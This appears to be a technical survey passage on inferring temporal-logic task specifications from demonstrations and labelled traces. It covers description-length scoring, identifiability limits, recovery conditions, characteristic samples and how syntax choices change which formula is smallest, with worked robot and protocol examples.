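| Demonstrations | Bits for p | Bits for G p | Posterior odds |
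|---|---|---|---|
| m | 3.32 + 7m | 6.64 + 4m | |
| 1 | 10.32 | 10.64 | 1.25 to 1 for p |
| 2 | 17.32 | 14.64 | 6.4 to 1 for G p |
| 3 | 24.32 | 18.64 | 51.2 to 1 for G p |

One demonstration slightly favours p, and two favour G p. A search for the smallest consistent formula would never move from p to G p, because p is consistent with any number of these demonstrations.

The score also partly protects against incidental regularities. Suppose q happens to be true at the start of every demonstration. The formula q ∧ G p accepts only eight traces, but it has four nodes, so its total is 13.29 + 3m bits. This falls below the total for G p only at the seventh demonstration. If q has nothing to do with the task, the chance that all seven demonstrations start with q true is 1 in 128. Other coincidences are possible, so the total risk is higher, but describing almost any of them takes extra nodes.

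The same traces would lead to a different answer if the user had drawn them at random from all 256 and labelled them. Positive traces that satisfy G p would not help the learner choose between p and G p, since both formulas predict the label, and the learner would still prefer p because it is shorter. It would have to wait for a trace on which the formulas disagree, but that wouldn't take long, since they disagree on 112 of the 256.

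### How temporal-logic learners score formulas

Real demonstrators don't choose uniformly from a list of traces. They act in an environment that makes some traces more likely than others, and they make mistakes. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, handle both with two numbers for each formula. The chance rate is the probability that random actions satisfy the formula, and the success rate is the probability that the demonstrator does. A demonstration that satisfies the formula has its probability under random actions multiplied by

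success rate / chance rate

and one that violates it has that probability multiplied by (1 − success rate) / (1 − chance rate). They derive this from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond the stated success rate.

The uniform example is the special case in which the demonstrator is perfect and all traces are equally likely. The chance rates of p and G p are then 1/2 and 1/16, and the formula again gives 7 and 4 bits per demonstration. The new model also allows for faulty demonstrations. Suppose nine of ten demonstrations satisfy G p and the tenth satisfies only p. If the learner estimates each success rate from the sample, p shortens the description of the demonstrations by 10 bits compared with random action, and G p shortens it by 31.4 bits. The learner therefore prefers G p by a wide margin, even though the tenth demonstration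 violates it.

This score has no term for formula size. Among formulas that the same demonstrations satisfy, the most restrictive one always scores highest, so with an unlimited choice of formulas the learner would return an exact list of the demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prevent this by searching only 930 candidates generated from a small grammar, which takes the place of a simplicity prior. In their test, a robot on a grid starts with the rules that it should recharge and avoid lava. From five demonstrations, the learner correctly infers the missing rule, not to recharge while wet.

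*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) makes the prior an explicit input that the user supplies. It also corrects the earlier model of the demonstrator for environments with chance events. The earlier model in effect assumes that the agent can foresee those events, so it wouldn't predict that an agent corrects its course after the wind blows it aside.

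A later method has both parts of the two-part code. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, give a task φ a probability proportional to e^(−U), where

U(φ) = size(φ) + θ · surprise(φ)

Size is the number of bits needed to encode the task φ. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that an agent pursuing φ would produce the demonstrations, and θ sets its weight. θ is set to 1, so the prior falls by a factor of e, rather than 2, with each additional bit. This gives a slightly stronger preference for small tasks than the standard two-part code.

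They test the method on deterministic finite automata, not LTL formulas. In one demonstration, the wind pushes an agent into water, and the agent then visits a drying tile before heading for the recharging tile. The search goes through the following steps:

1. The learner picks a small automaton consistent with its current list of labelled traces, which is empty at first.
2. A planner calculates how an agent pursuing that task would tend to act, and so how surprising the demonstrations are. If the task is just to recharge and avoid lava, the detour to the drying tile is surprising.
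3. The learner finds a trace whose label, if reversed, would make the demonstrations less surprising. Here it marks the direct route from the water to the recharging tile as negative.
4. It adds this trace to the list and starts again.

The method therefore still searches for a small consistent automaton, but it uses labels that the learner has guessed. Given two complete demonstrations, or one incomplete demonstration and prior knowledge of the rest of the task, it found that the agent must dry off before it recharges. The learned automata still differed from the target in other ways. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues attribute much of this to the fact that different tasks can lead to nearly the same behaviour in the given grid. For example, if a task forbids a certain kind of tile and the grid has none, no demonstration in that grid can reveal the prohibition.

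Combining a formula's size and fit into a single score requires deciding how much weight to give each. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) avoid this decision in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. They measure size in nodes and fit by a violation cost, which is roughly the number of moments one would have to delete from a trace to make it satisfy the formula, with later moments counting less. They compare this cost with that of random behaviour and keep every formula that no other formula beats on both measures. The user then chooses among these formulas.

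Trading size against fit doesn't help if a wrong formula is better on both measures. In one of Kasenberg and Scheutz's tests, which interprets formulas over infinite traces, a cleaning robot follows the rule G((X vacuum) U roomClean). This rule has five nodes and requires the robot to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. The simpler G F roomClean has three nodes and requires only that the room is clean again and again. It also fits better, scoring −75.16 against −75.11, where lower is better. The search generated the actual rule but discarded it every time, and no weighting of size against fit would have changed that. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that the simpler formulas arguably describe the robot's behaviour better. That may be true, but those formulas would also permit a robot that waits before it starts vacuuming.

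In their other test, the result depended on how the learner measured fit. An agent tries at every step to reach a good state but succeeds only 1% of the time. Its actual goal is G good. When the learner scored only the states that occurred, G good did no better than G false, a rule that nothing can satisfy, and 18 of 20 runs returned G false. When the learner scored the agent's choice of actions, G good survived in all 20 runs. The two formulas are the same size, so a preference for short formulas couldn't have caused the difference.

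*LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Afzal, Gambhir and colleagues, 2021) favors simpler formulas through a discounted score rather than a count of nodes or bits. The method allows only F and G as temporal operators and scores each consistent formula on the positive traces. A proposition scores 1 if it is true. Each operator multiplies the score by a nesting discount β, and a temporal discount α reduces the weight of later moments. Both discounts are between 0 and 1.

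On a four-moment trace with p true throughout, p scores 1 and G p scores β(1 + α + α² + α³). G p ranks higher than p when α = β = 0.9, with a score of 3.10, but lower when α = β = 0.5, with a score of 0.94. More demonstrations of this kind don't change the ranking, because each one gives the two formulas the same scores again. The user's choice of discounts therefore determines the ranking from the first demonstration, whereas in the two-part code, evidence for G p builds up with each demonstration.

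The rule also doesn't do everything Afzal and colleagues intend. They want G(p ∨ q) to score well on a trace that alternates between p and q, and badly on one where p alone is true throughout, since q then contributes nothing. But the score for "or" is an average, and exactly one of the two propositions is true at every moment of both traces, so traces of equal length get identical scores. The rule still ranks G p above G(p ∨ q) on the second trace.

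### Preferences and errors

All the scores for demonstrations depend on some assumption about how the person behaves. Suppose the user in the four-moment example only wants p to be true at the start, but out of habit never switches it off. Each demonstration then satisfies G p. If it takes b bits to describe the habit, there are two competing explanations:

- The user wants G p and has no habit, at a cost of 6.64 + 4m bits.
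- The user wants p and has the habit, at a cost of 3.32 + b + 4m bits.

The difference is 3.32 − b bits, and it doesn't depend on m. A learner can't determine from any number of demonstrations whether the user wants p to stay true or just leaves it on.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general result of this kind. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, meaning what the person does in each situation. The paper assumes the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help.

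Many planner–reward pairs produce the same policy. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner outputs the policy directly. In another, the person wants only to follow the policy, and the planner is perfectly rational. In a third, the reward function penalises following the policy, and the planner always chooses the worst action according to that function.

One might hope that these explanations are more complicated than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, which is MDL with a general programming language as the code. They show that the hope fails in any reasonable language:

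1. Given any pair that fits, a short program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function.
2. Given the policy, another short program can build any of the three degenerate pairs.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant longer than the simplest pair that fits.

They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward function in the true pair gives a pair that fits equally well and is almost the same length. The reversed planner does the opposite of what the original would do with any given reward function, so the two reversals cancel out. In their example, Alice calls a bet in poker, which is consistent with two exactly opposite goals. She may want to win money and have worked out that Bob probably has the weaker hand, or she may want Bob to win and take his confidence as a sign of the stronger hand.

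The last part of the argument is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is longer than the degenerate ones because it has to include detailed facts about human bias. But the behaviour results from those facts, so the shortest way to produce it may include them too. If so, the true pair could be as short as any other. Even then, the razor would not be fully reliable, because the true pair would lead the reversed pair by only a few bits. A lead of ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1, but those odds come entirely from the choice of programming language, and no observation of the person's behaviour will change them.

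### Fixing the model of the demonstrator

One reply is that temporal-logic learners fix a model of the demonstrator in advance and infer only the formula, not the planner. The original p and G p calculation assumes that the demonstrator chooses uniformly from the accepted traces. This rules out the habit as an explanation, so two demonstrations are enough to favour G p.

The 2017 model by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues needs such an assumption to distinguish the reversed pair, φ and ¬φ. When the observed success rate matches the assumed one, a demonstrator who pursues φ and succeeds 90% of the time is indistinguishable from one who pursues ¬φ and fails 90% of the time. They remove this ambiguity by requiring the demonstrator to do at least as well as random action. Noisy labels have the same symmetry, since φ with a 5% error rate predicts the same labels as ¬φ with a 95% error rate. The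 usual solution is to assume an error rate below one half.

These assumptions are sensible, but they aren't preferences for simplicity, and the demonstrations don't imply them. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions and say any such learner needs them. The reply is therefore consistent with their theorem, since it supplies what the theorem shows to be missing. Whether these assumptions are enough depends on how much ambiguity remains under the fixed model and on what happens if the model is wrong.

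Some ambiguity usually remains. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that under most of the common models of how rewards lead to behaviour, several reward functions fit the same policy. The same is true of formulas. If the demonstrator chooses uniformly among acceptable traces, two formulas that accept different traces will eventually produce different demonstrations. But if the demonstrator always performs the easiest acceptable trace, and that trace keeps p true throughout, then p and G p will always produce identical demonstrations, and the learner will select p only because of the size term.

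Work on reward machines, which are automata that give rewards based on what has happened so far, defines success in a way that accepts this limit. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) assumes that the learner observes part of an optimal policy. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) aims to find a minimal machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning that it leads to the same optimal behaviour. This is a weaker standard than recovering the true machine, because two machines can lead to the same optimal behaviour in one environment and to different optimal behaviour in another.

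A wrong model can do more damage than an incomplete one. In the earlier example, the user wants only p and leaves it on out of habit. If the learner assumes uniform choice, each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of G p by eight. After five demonstrations, the odds are about 3,300 to 1 in favour of the wrong formula, and they keep rising with more demonstrations. A search for the smallest consistent formula would have stayed with p, which happens to be right.

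*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that if a learner assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, no deviation from that assumption is safe. A model in which people choose better actions more often, but not always, tolerates many kinds of deviation. The maximum causal entropy model, which two of the methods above use, lies in between. These results concern reward functions, and temporal formulas may behave differently. Skalse and Abate consider it unrealistic to expect an error-free model of human behaviour.

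Labelled traces avoid much of this difficulty because a label records whether the user accepts a trace, so the learner doesn't have to guess why the user acted as they did. In the example, the user can label {p}; {}; {}; {}, a trace that no demonstration would have shown. If the user accepts it, the task can't be G p, whatever the user's habits are.

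## When the traces force the intended formula, and when a shorter one wins

The user's label on the trace {p}; {}; {}; {} settled a question that no number of demonstrations could. A learner that returns the smallest consistent formula has only such labels as evidence, so the formula it returns depends heavily on which traces the user labels. If the labels are correct and the learner's language can express the target formula, there is an exact test of whether a sample is good enough to recover it.

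### The recovery condition

Suppose a learner returns a smallest formula consistent with the labelled traces, breaking ties arbitrarily. Let n be the size of the shortest formula equivalent to the target. The learner is certain to recover the target if and only if every formula of size n or less that is not equivalent to the target misclassifies at least one of the traces.

To prove this, suppose first that the sample refutes all those formulas. The labels follow the target, so the shortest formula equivalent to the target is consistent with the sample, and the learner returns a formula with at most n nodes. Every consistent formula that small is equivalent to the target, so the learner has recovered it.

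Now suppose that some inequivalent formula ψ with at most n nodes fits the sample. There are two cases:

- If the smallest consistent formula has fewer than n nodes, the learner is certain to be wrong, because no formula that short is equivalent to the target.
- Otherwise ψ has exactly n nodes and ties with the target, so the learner may return ψ.

The condition concerns only formulas with at most n nodes, and it does not require a particular number of traces. Suppose the target is F deliver, so n = 2. With the propositions pickup and deliver, there are ten formulas of size 1 or 2. The acceptable trace {}; {}; {deliver} rules out seven of them, including deliver, X deliver and G deliver. The unacceptable trace {}, which has a single moment, rules out ¬pickup and ¬deliver. Only F deliver is left, so two traces are enough.

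Even a thousand traces may not rule out a formula shorter than the intended one. If every positive trace has a delivery at its first moment and no negative trace contains a delivery, the one-node formula `deliver` fits them all.

The robot's pickup rule has eight nodes, and there are 1,249,914 formulas of up to that size over two propositions. One label can refute thousands of them, so refuting them doesn't take a million traces. Every label that Roy and Huang's learner requests refutes its current formula or a rival, so comparing all the rivals in a bounded class eventually satisfies the condition.

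### Identification in the limit

The standard model for studying whether a learner will always find the intended formula if the user keeps labelling traces forever comes from a 1967 paper by E. Mark Gold. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes it in detail. The learner receives an endless sequence of examples and names a hypothesis after each one. It identifies the target in the limit if, from some step on, it always returns the same correct hypothesis. Gold considered two kinds of data. An informant eventually presents every possible string with its correct label. A text eventually presents every string in the target language and nothing else.

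With an informant, the smallest consistent formula gets there:

1. Only finitely many formulas have n nodes or fewer.
2. Each one that isn't equivalent to the target disagrees with it on some finite trace.
3. The informant eventually presents that trace, and the formula stays refuted from then on.
4. After the last of these traces, the recovery condition holds permanently.

Gold's definition also requires the learner to settle on a single hypothesis. A solver that breaks ties unpredictably might keep switching forever between equivalent formulas, such as G ¬p and ¬F p. Breaking ties in a fixed order prevents this.

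The guarantee has serious limits. The learner can't detect when it has received all the necessary traces, so the user can't tell when to stop adding them. A single wrong label makes the intended formula inconsistent with the data, so a learner that returns only consistent formulas can never return it.

The proof also doesn't depend on trying short formulas first. A learner that tries every 40-node formula and then all the others by size still converges, because only finitely many formulas come before the target in that order too. Identification in the limit therefore gives no more reason to prefer short formulas than the counting theorem did.

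A text isn't enough for a smallest-formula learner, which keeps outputting p when the target is G p. No other learner can identify every temporal formula from a text either. Gold's argument applies because, for any finite set of traces, some temporal formula accepts exactly that set. Suppose we show a learner one trace repeatedly until it settles on a formula that accepts only that trace, as it must to succeed when that formula is the target. We then add a second trace and repeat both until it settles on a formula that accepts only those two. Continuing through a list of all traces produces a valid text for "true" on which the learner changes its formula infinitely often.

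### Finite samples that are enough

The proof for informants also shows how to build a finite sample. For each formula of size n or less that isn't equivalent to the target, the sample includes one trace on which the two disagree. The sample still works if more correctly labelled traces are added, because they can't make a refuted formula consistent again.

A sample with this stability is called a characteristic sample for the learner. ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues (2026) show in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* that every LTL formula over finite traces has one, and the proof is in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026). Their learner returns the first consistent formula in an order sorted by length and then alphabetically, and a teacher supplies one trace to distinguish the target from each formula that comes before it. Because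 the order breaks ties, the teacher can ignore formulas of the same length that come after the target.

This construction can need exponentially many traces. Camacho and McIlraith reach a similar bound by assuming that each new example rules out at least one formula that fitted all the earlier ones. Ten Cate and colleagues cite a result by Barzdin and Freivalds that a polynomial number can suffice. However, the definition allows the learner to be chosen to suit the samples, so the result doesn't guarantee that a polynomial number is enough for a learner that returns the smallest formula. Ten Cate and colleagues also obtain a doubly exponential upper bound on the combined length of the examples by translating formulas into automata, and they leave open whether shorter samples exist.

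The teacher also has to know the target formula, and a user who could list the traces that separate it from every shorter formula would have little need for a learner.

One might hope for a sample so good that any consistent learner would recover the target, with no preference for short formulas. ten Cate and colleagues say that such a sample uniquely characterises the formula, and they show that this is rarely possible. With at least two propositions and at least one temporal operator, every formula has a finite characterising sample only if the learner's operators all come from one of these sets, where XF means "at some strictly later moment":

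- XF, X, ∧ and true
- F, ∨, true and false
- F, ¬, true and false
- F, XF, X and true
- X and ¬
- XF and ¬

None of these sets contains U, and none contains both ∧ and ∨. Some of them work because they can express so little. With F, ¬ and the constants, for example, formulas have only finitely many distinct meanings. The set with XF, X and ∧ works instead because one positive trace can act as a size limit. A formula built from these operators accepts a trace of d + 1 moments, with every proposition true at each moment, only if the formula's temporal operators are nested at most d deep. Finitely many more traces can then distinguish the intended formula from the others that remain.

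Whether traces single out one formula depends on which operators the learner can use. The same paper gives an example with one acceptable trace, {p}; {p}, and two unacceptable traces, {}; {p} and {p}; {}. These uniquely characterise p ∧ X p if the learner has only X and ∧, but if it also has ∨, (p ∧ X p) ∨ q fits them too.

In the full logic, no finite sample can characterise any formula φ. Let k be the length of the longest trace in the sample, and write Xᵏ for k copies of X. The formula Xᵏ true holds on exactly those traces with more than k moments, so φ ∨ Xᵏ true and φ ∧ ¬Xᵏ true both agree with φ on the sample. On longer traces, the first is always true and the second is always false, so at least one isn't equivalent to φ.

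Rivals of this kind have to grow as the traces get longer, so a learner that prefers short formulas passes over them. A finite sample can therefore be enough for a smallest-formula learner even though it can't be enough for every learner. Ordering formulas by size helps here, but any other fixed order would also leave only finitely many rivals ahead of the target.

ten Cate and colleagues also consider patterns that stand for infinitely many traces, which they call schematic examples. Two of them characterise F(p ∧ q) against every other LTL formula over finite traces. The acceptable pattern is any number of moments, then one with both p and q, then any number more. The unacceptable pattern is any number of moments, none of which has both. Every non-empty trace matches one of these two patterns, so here the user has written out the whole rule in another notation. The researchers prove that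 such patterns are sufficient for all formulas built from XF, ∧, ∨ and the constants, and they expect that no finite set of patterns is enough for the full logic.

### How a requirement gets dropped

The recovery condition is hard to check by hand, but one common failure is easy to spot. Suppose the user has two requirements, φ1 and φ2, and the target is φ1 ∧ φ2. If every negative trace violates φ1, then φ1 alone is consistent with the traces, because every positive trace satisfies both requirements. It is also shorter than φ1 ∧ φ2 by the size of φ2 plus one node for the "and", so the learner will never return φ1 ∧ φ2.

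Recovery could still succeed if the conjunction were equivalent to a formula no longer than φ1. For instance, (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ ¬q) is equivalent to p. When the requirements are independent, as they often are in real tasks, the second one is lost.

More positive traces can't help, since φ1 accepts them all. The user needs a negative trace that satisfies φ1 and violates φ2. With several requirements, the user needs a separate negative trace for each, one that violates only that requirement, so ten requirements take at least ten negative traces. Real failures make poor examples because a failed run often violates several requirements at once.

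Disjunctions, by contrast, depend on the positive traces. If the target is φ1 ∨ φ2 and every positive trace satisfies φ1, then φ1 alone fits all the traces. The sample therefore needs one positive trace that satisfies only φ1 and another that satisfies only φ2.

An "if … then" rule holds when, at every moment, either the trigger is absent or the response follows. The looser robot rule, G(pickup → F deliver), has five nodes, but a three-node formula can sometimes fit the positive traces. If none of them contains a pickup, G ¬pickup fits. If they all end with a delivery, G F deliver fits. The single positive trace {pickup}; {deliver}; {} rules out both shorter formulas.

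### The hazard and the goal

A small sample shows an incidental regularity beating the intended rule. A user wants a robot never to enter a hazard, which is G ¬hazard. The user labels two successful runs and two failures:

- acceptable: {}; {}; {goal}
- acceptable: {}; {goal}
- unacceptable: {}; {hazard}; {}
- unacceptable: {}; {}; {hazard}

At size 1, goal and hazard are both false at the start of every trace, so both formulas reject the positive traces. At size 2, ¬goal and ¬hazard accept everything. X goal rejects the first positive trace, since the robot reaches the goal only at the third moment. G goal, F hazard, G hazard and X hazard also reject at least one positive trace. Only F goal fits, so it is the one smallest consistent formula. (If ¬hazard counted as one node, G ¬hazard would tie with it.)

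The formula F goal accepts the trace {}; {hazard}; {goal}, so a planner given this formula as the task could send the robot straight through the hazard. Nothing in the sample is wrong or unusual. The robot reached the goal on its good runs and never reached it on its bad ones.

Adding a run that reaches the goal and then enters the hazard rules out F goal, because the user rejects that run and F goal accepts it. But G F goal, which on finite traces requires the goal to be true at the last moment, still fits all five traces. It ties with the intended rule, G ¬hazard, because both have three nodes.

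A run in which nothing happens works better:

| Added trace | User's label | F goal | G F goal | G ¬hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {}; {goal}; {hazard} | unacceptable | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| {}; {}; {} | acceptable | rejects | rejects | accepts |

Of the 58 formulas with at most three nodes over these two propositions, eight are consistent with the original four traces. Six are about reaching the goal, and the other two are G ¬hazard and its equivalent ¬F hazard. The idle run rules out all six goal formulas. The recovery condition then holds, and every smallest-formula learner returns the intended rule, even without the run that enters the hazard after the goal.

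Few people would think to provide the idle run, which neither achieves anything nor breaks the rule. It works because it separates the hazard from the goal, which varied together in the original sample.

Now suppose the user also wanted the robot to reach the goal, so the target was F goal ∧ G ¬hazard. All four original labels would be the same. Both negative traces violate both requirements, so the learner needs only one requirement to reject them, and it keeps F goal because it is shorter. This user would label the idle run unacceptable. The original sample fits both intentions equally well, so no method of choosing a formula from it could be right for both users.

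For the user with two requirements, each requirement needs its own negative trace, but that doesn't guarantee recovery of the intended formula. The idle run violates only F goal, and {}; {hazard}; {goal} violates only G ¬hazard. With both labelled unacceptable, the four-node formula ¬hazard U goal still fits all six traces, while the intended conjunction has six nodes. The shorter formula forbids the hazard only until the robot first reaches the goal. Labelling the run {}; {goal}; {hazard} unacceptable rules that formula out, but ¬hazard U G goal, with five nodes, still fits.

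### Formulas that look only at the start

Several published examples of unintended formulas involve the first moment of the traces. If no positive trace has the same first moment as a negative one, some formula without temporal operators always fits. It describes the first moment of each positive trace and joins the descriptions with "or". When a single proposition is enough to tell the first moments apart, that one-node formula is smaller than any formula with a temporal operator.

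Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, describe a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. They interpret formulas over infinite traces. In the positive trace, the robot starts in A and then stays in B. In the negative trace, it starts in B, enters R and never leaves. The developer wants to rule out getting stuck in R, which G F ¬R expresses. They say a learner may instead return A ∧ X(G B), which requires the robot to start in A and be in B from the next step on.

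That formula fits, but a smallest-formula learner wouldn't return it, because the formula A separates the two traces with only one node. The example understates the problem, since A doesn't describe the robot's movements at all.

Adding traces removes these formulas, though others replace them:

- A negative trace that starts in A and then stays in R refutes A. The formula X B, with two nodes, then fits.
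- A positive trace that goes from B to R and then stays in B refutes both X B and A ∧ X(G B). The formula G F B, with three nodes, then fits.
- A positive trace that goes from B to R and then stays in A refutes G F B.

Even then, ¬XXR fits the traces and has four nodes, the same as G F ¬R. It requires only that the robot not be in R at the third moment, which excludes both negative traces because the robot is in R by then. A negative trace in which the robot gets stuck in R later would rule out ¬XXR.

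Kouteili and colleagues don't give a sample for their example, in which the learner returns a ∨ ¬b instead of G(a → F b), but one is easy to construct over finite traces. With semicolons separating moments, the acceptable traces are {} and {a, b}; {a, b}, and the unacceptable trace is {b}; {a}. These labels match G(a → F b), since only the unacceptable trace has an a with no b at the same moment or later. The smallest consistent formula is b → a, which has three nodes and is equivalent to a ∨ ¬b. No other formula of that size or smaller fits. The unacceptable trace violates G(a → F b) at its second moment, but it also starts with b and without a, which neither acceptable trace does.

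The trace {a}, labelled unacceptable, refutes b → a. The four-node formula G(a → b) then fits, because every a in the acceptable traces so far occurs at the same moment as a b. Labelling {a}; {b} as acceptable refutes that formula too. F G(a → b), which checks a → b only at the last moment, still fits and has five nodes, like the target. The user can refute it by labelling {a}; {} as unacceptable.

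The best way to rule out formulas that describe only the start of a trace is to include two traces, one acceptable and one not, that begin in the same way. If they agree on their first k moments, no formula that has X as its only temporal operator and nests it fewer than k deep can separate them. A formula that separates them must nest X at least k deep or use F, G or U. As k grows, formulas that rely on X alone get longer, and those that use the other operators become the shorter choice.

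Larger samples don't always avoid the problem. Kouteili and colleagues generated 20 positive and 20 negative traces for each of 60 benchmark specifications from a competition in automatic controller design. An unconstrained learner that minimises size found formulas for 18 of the 60 specifications within three minutes. Nine were unrealisable, meaning that no controller could satisfy them under every possible behaviour of its environment. The researchers call the other nine trivial because a single-state controller satisfies them. This test measures whether a formula is useful for building a controller, not whether it matches the original specification, but a trivial formula probably misses most of what its specification required.

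### Regularities that more runs cannot remove

Zhang and colleagues give another example that seems to show a limit on what traces can achieve. Two processes, numbered 0 and 1, share a resource that only one of them may use at a time. Each process repeats five steps:

1. a1: do unrelated work.
2. a2: raise its flag.
3. a3: wait until the other process's flag is down.
4. cs: use the resource, in what programmers call the critical section.
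5. a4: lower its flag.

The proposition a1_0 is true when process 0 is about to carry out step a1, and the other propositions work the same way. Given one positive trace, an existing learner may return the formula a1_0. The paper remarks that more traces may not change this, because a1_0 is true at the start of every possible run.

The remark is correct for positive traces but not for negative ones. Every positive trace satisfies a1_0, and no formula has fewer nodes. In the paper's next example, both processes raise their flags and then wait for each other forever. This run has the same first moment as every other run, so it satisfies a1_0, and labelling it as unacceptable rules that formula out. The label also rules out every other formula without temporal operators, because those formulas depend only on the first moment.

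The formula the learner returns next again depends on the details. Suppose process 0 uses the resource in the positive trace, and in the negative trace both processes get stuck before either uses it. Then F cs_0, which has only two nodes, fits both traces. The analyst wants G(a3_0 → F cs_0), which holds when process 0 gets its turn every time it waits. A negative trace in which process 0 uses the resource once and gets stuck on its next attempt would rule out F cs_0 but not the intended formula. The program can produce such a run, so the analyst could find it in a log or generate it.

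The remark applies more strongly to the paper's other target, G ¬(cs_0 ∧ cs_1), the rule that the two processes never use the resource at the same time. Each process raises its own flag before checking the other's, so whichever raises its flag second finds the other flag up and waits. Every run of this program therefore satisfies the rule. Every run also satisfies a1_0, so the two formulas are equivalent on the program's runs, and no log of those runs, however long, can distinguish them.

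The formula about available stacks that Camacho and McIlraith learned from shipping plans may be a similar case, since more plans from the same planner might also have been consistent with it.

Gold's guarantee doesn't apply to such logs, because an informant has to present every trace, including those the system can't produce. To recover the rule about the shared resource, the analyst has to invent a trace in which both processes use it at once and label it unacceptable. That trace should start in the usual state so that it rules out a1_0. The positive traces also have to show each process using the resource. If process 0 never does, the three-node formula G ¬cs_0 fits and is chosen over the five-node rule.

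Zhang and colleagues conclude that users should also be able to constrain the formula's shape, partly because it is hard to find a set of traces that captures an intention precisely. Suitable traces exist for any target the language can express, but in this example the analyst can write the decisive trace only if they already know what the program must never do.

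## How the choice of syntax changes which formula is smallest

Zhang and colleagues want users to have some control over a formula's shape. A learner's designers already have some, because they decide which operators it may use and how much each one adds to a formula's size. Those decisions can change which consistent formula is smallest, even when the traces stay the same.

Take a single proposition p and three labelled traces:

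- acceptable: {p}; {p}; {p}
- acceptable: {p}; {p}; {p}; {p}
- unacceptable: {p}; {p}; {}

If the syntax includes G as an operator, G p is the only smallest consistent formula. At size 1, p holds on all three traces. At size 2, F p and X p also hold on all three and ¬p holds on none, so only G p separates the traces.

Many definitions of LTL have two basic temporal operators, X and U, and treat F and G as abbreviations. If the learner has to write these out, F p becomes true U p, and G p becomes ¬(true U ¬p), which has five nodes. The smallest consistent formula is then X X p, which has three nodes and requires p only at the third moment.

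The trace {p}; {p}; {p}; {} satisfies X X p but not G p. The first learner, which returns G p, recovers the task from three traces if the user wants p to stay true, but the second learner's X X p is correct if the user cares only about whether p holds at the third moment.

The missing operator matters so much because, under the recovery condition, a sample has to rule out every formula that is no longer than the target and not equivalent to it. Suppose both languages include the constant true and the operators ¬, ∧, ∨, →, X and U, and the first adds F and G. In the first language, G p has two nodes, and there are 10 formulas of that size or smaller. In the second, the shortest equivalent of G p has five nodes, and there are 814 formulas of that size or smaller. Many of the 814 are equivalent to one another, but a learner using the second language still needs a much more informative sample.

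### How learners measure size

Neider and Gavran define F and G as abbreviations, but their solver gives each a single node, just like ¬, ∧, ∨, →, X and U. They count distinct subformulas, so a repeated subformula counts only once. Bathie and colleagues count every node of the syntax tree, and their search takes the operator set as an input. Roy and Huang also count tree nodes, but they allow ¬ only in front of a proposition and count a negated proposition as one node.

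These conventions give different sizes for the same rule. The last column writes each formula with only ¬, ∧, X, U and true, after cancelling double negations:

| Formula | Tree nodes | Distinct subformulas | Negated proposition as one node | F, G and → written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G p | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| F goal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| G ¬hazard | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| G(pickup → F deliver) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
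| G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) | 8 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Counting a negated proposition as one node is what makes F goal and G ¬hazard tie in the hazard sample.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of sharing with F p ∨ F G p and F G p ∨ F G p. The first has six tree nodes and five distinct subformulas, and the second has seven and four. A smallest-formula learner would return neither, because they are equivalent to F p and F G p. But sharing can also affect which formula a learner returns:

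- acceptable: {p, q}; {p}
- acceptable: {p, q}; {p}; {}
- unacceptable: {p}; {}
- unacceptable: {q}; {p}

If the learner measures size by counting nodes in the syntax tree, the smallest consistent formula is p ∧ q, which has three nodes. The formula p ∧ X p is also consistent but has four. If the learner counts distinct subformulas instead, it counts p only once in p ∧ X p, so both formulas have size three. A user who wants p to hold at the first two moments might then get the right formula, but can't if the learner counts tree nodes.

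Zhang and colleagues' tool, ATLAS, minimises the number of links between nodes instead of the number of nodes. In a tree this makes no difference, because a tree always has one fewer link than nodes. But ATLAS allows sharing, and here p ∧ q has two links and p ∧ X p has three, so p ∧ q is again the smaller formula.

All these counts give every operator the same weight by convention. In the opening example, if G counted as two nodes, G p would tie with X X p, and if it counted as three, X X p would be smaller. A designer who knew how often people use each operator could give the common ones lower weights, just as an efficient code gives common symbols shorter codewords.

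The same problem affects comparisons between learners. Bathie and colleagues compare their tool with one that runs on graphics processors, and say that comparing formula sizes "makes little sense" because the other tool uses fewer operators. They still report that the other tool's formulas are on average 1.09 times as large as the shortest formula found in any of their runs, against 1.02 for their own. Some of that gap may come from the difference in operators rather than the quality of the search.

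### When one language needs much longer formulas

In the table, changing the operators adds at most a few nodes. Between some languages, the difference in length has no upper limit.

Property Specification Language (PSL) is an industrial standard that adds regular expressions to LTL. Roy, Fisman and Neider, in *Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language* (2020), give a series of samples over infinite traces, one for each positive whole number n. In the acceptable trace, p is true for 2n + 1 moments, false once, and then true forever. In the unacceptable trace, p is true for only 2n moments before the gap. One PSL formula fits every sample in the series:

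(p ∘ p)* ↦ X p

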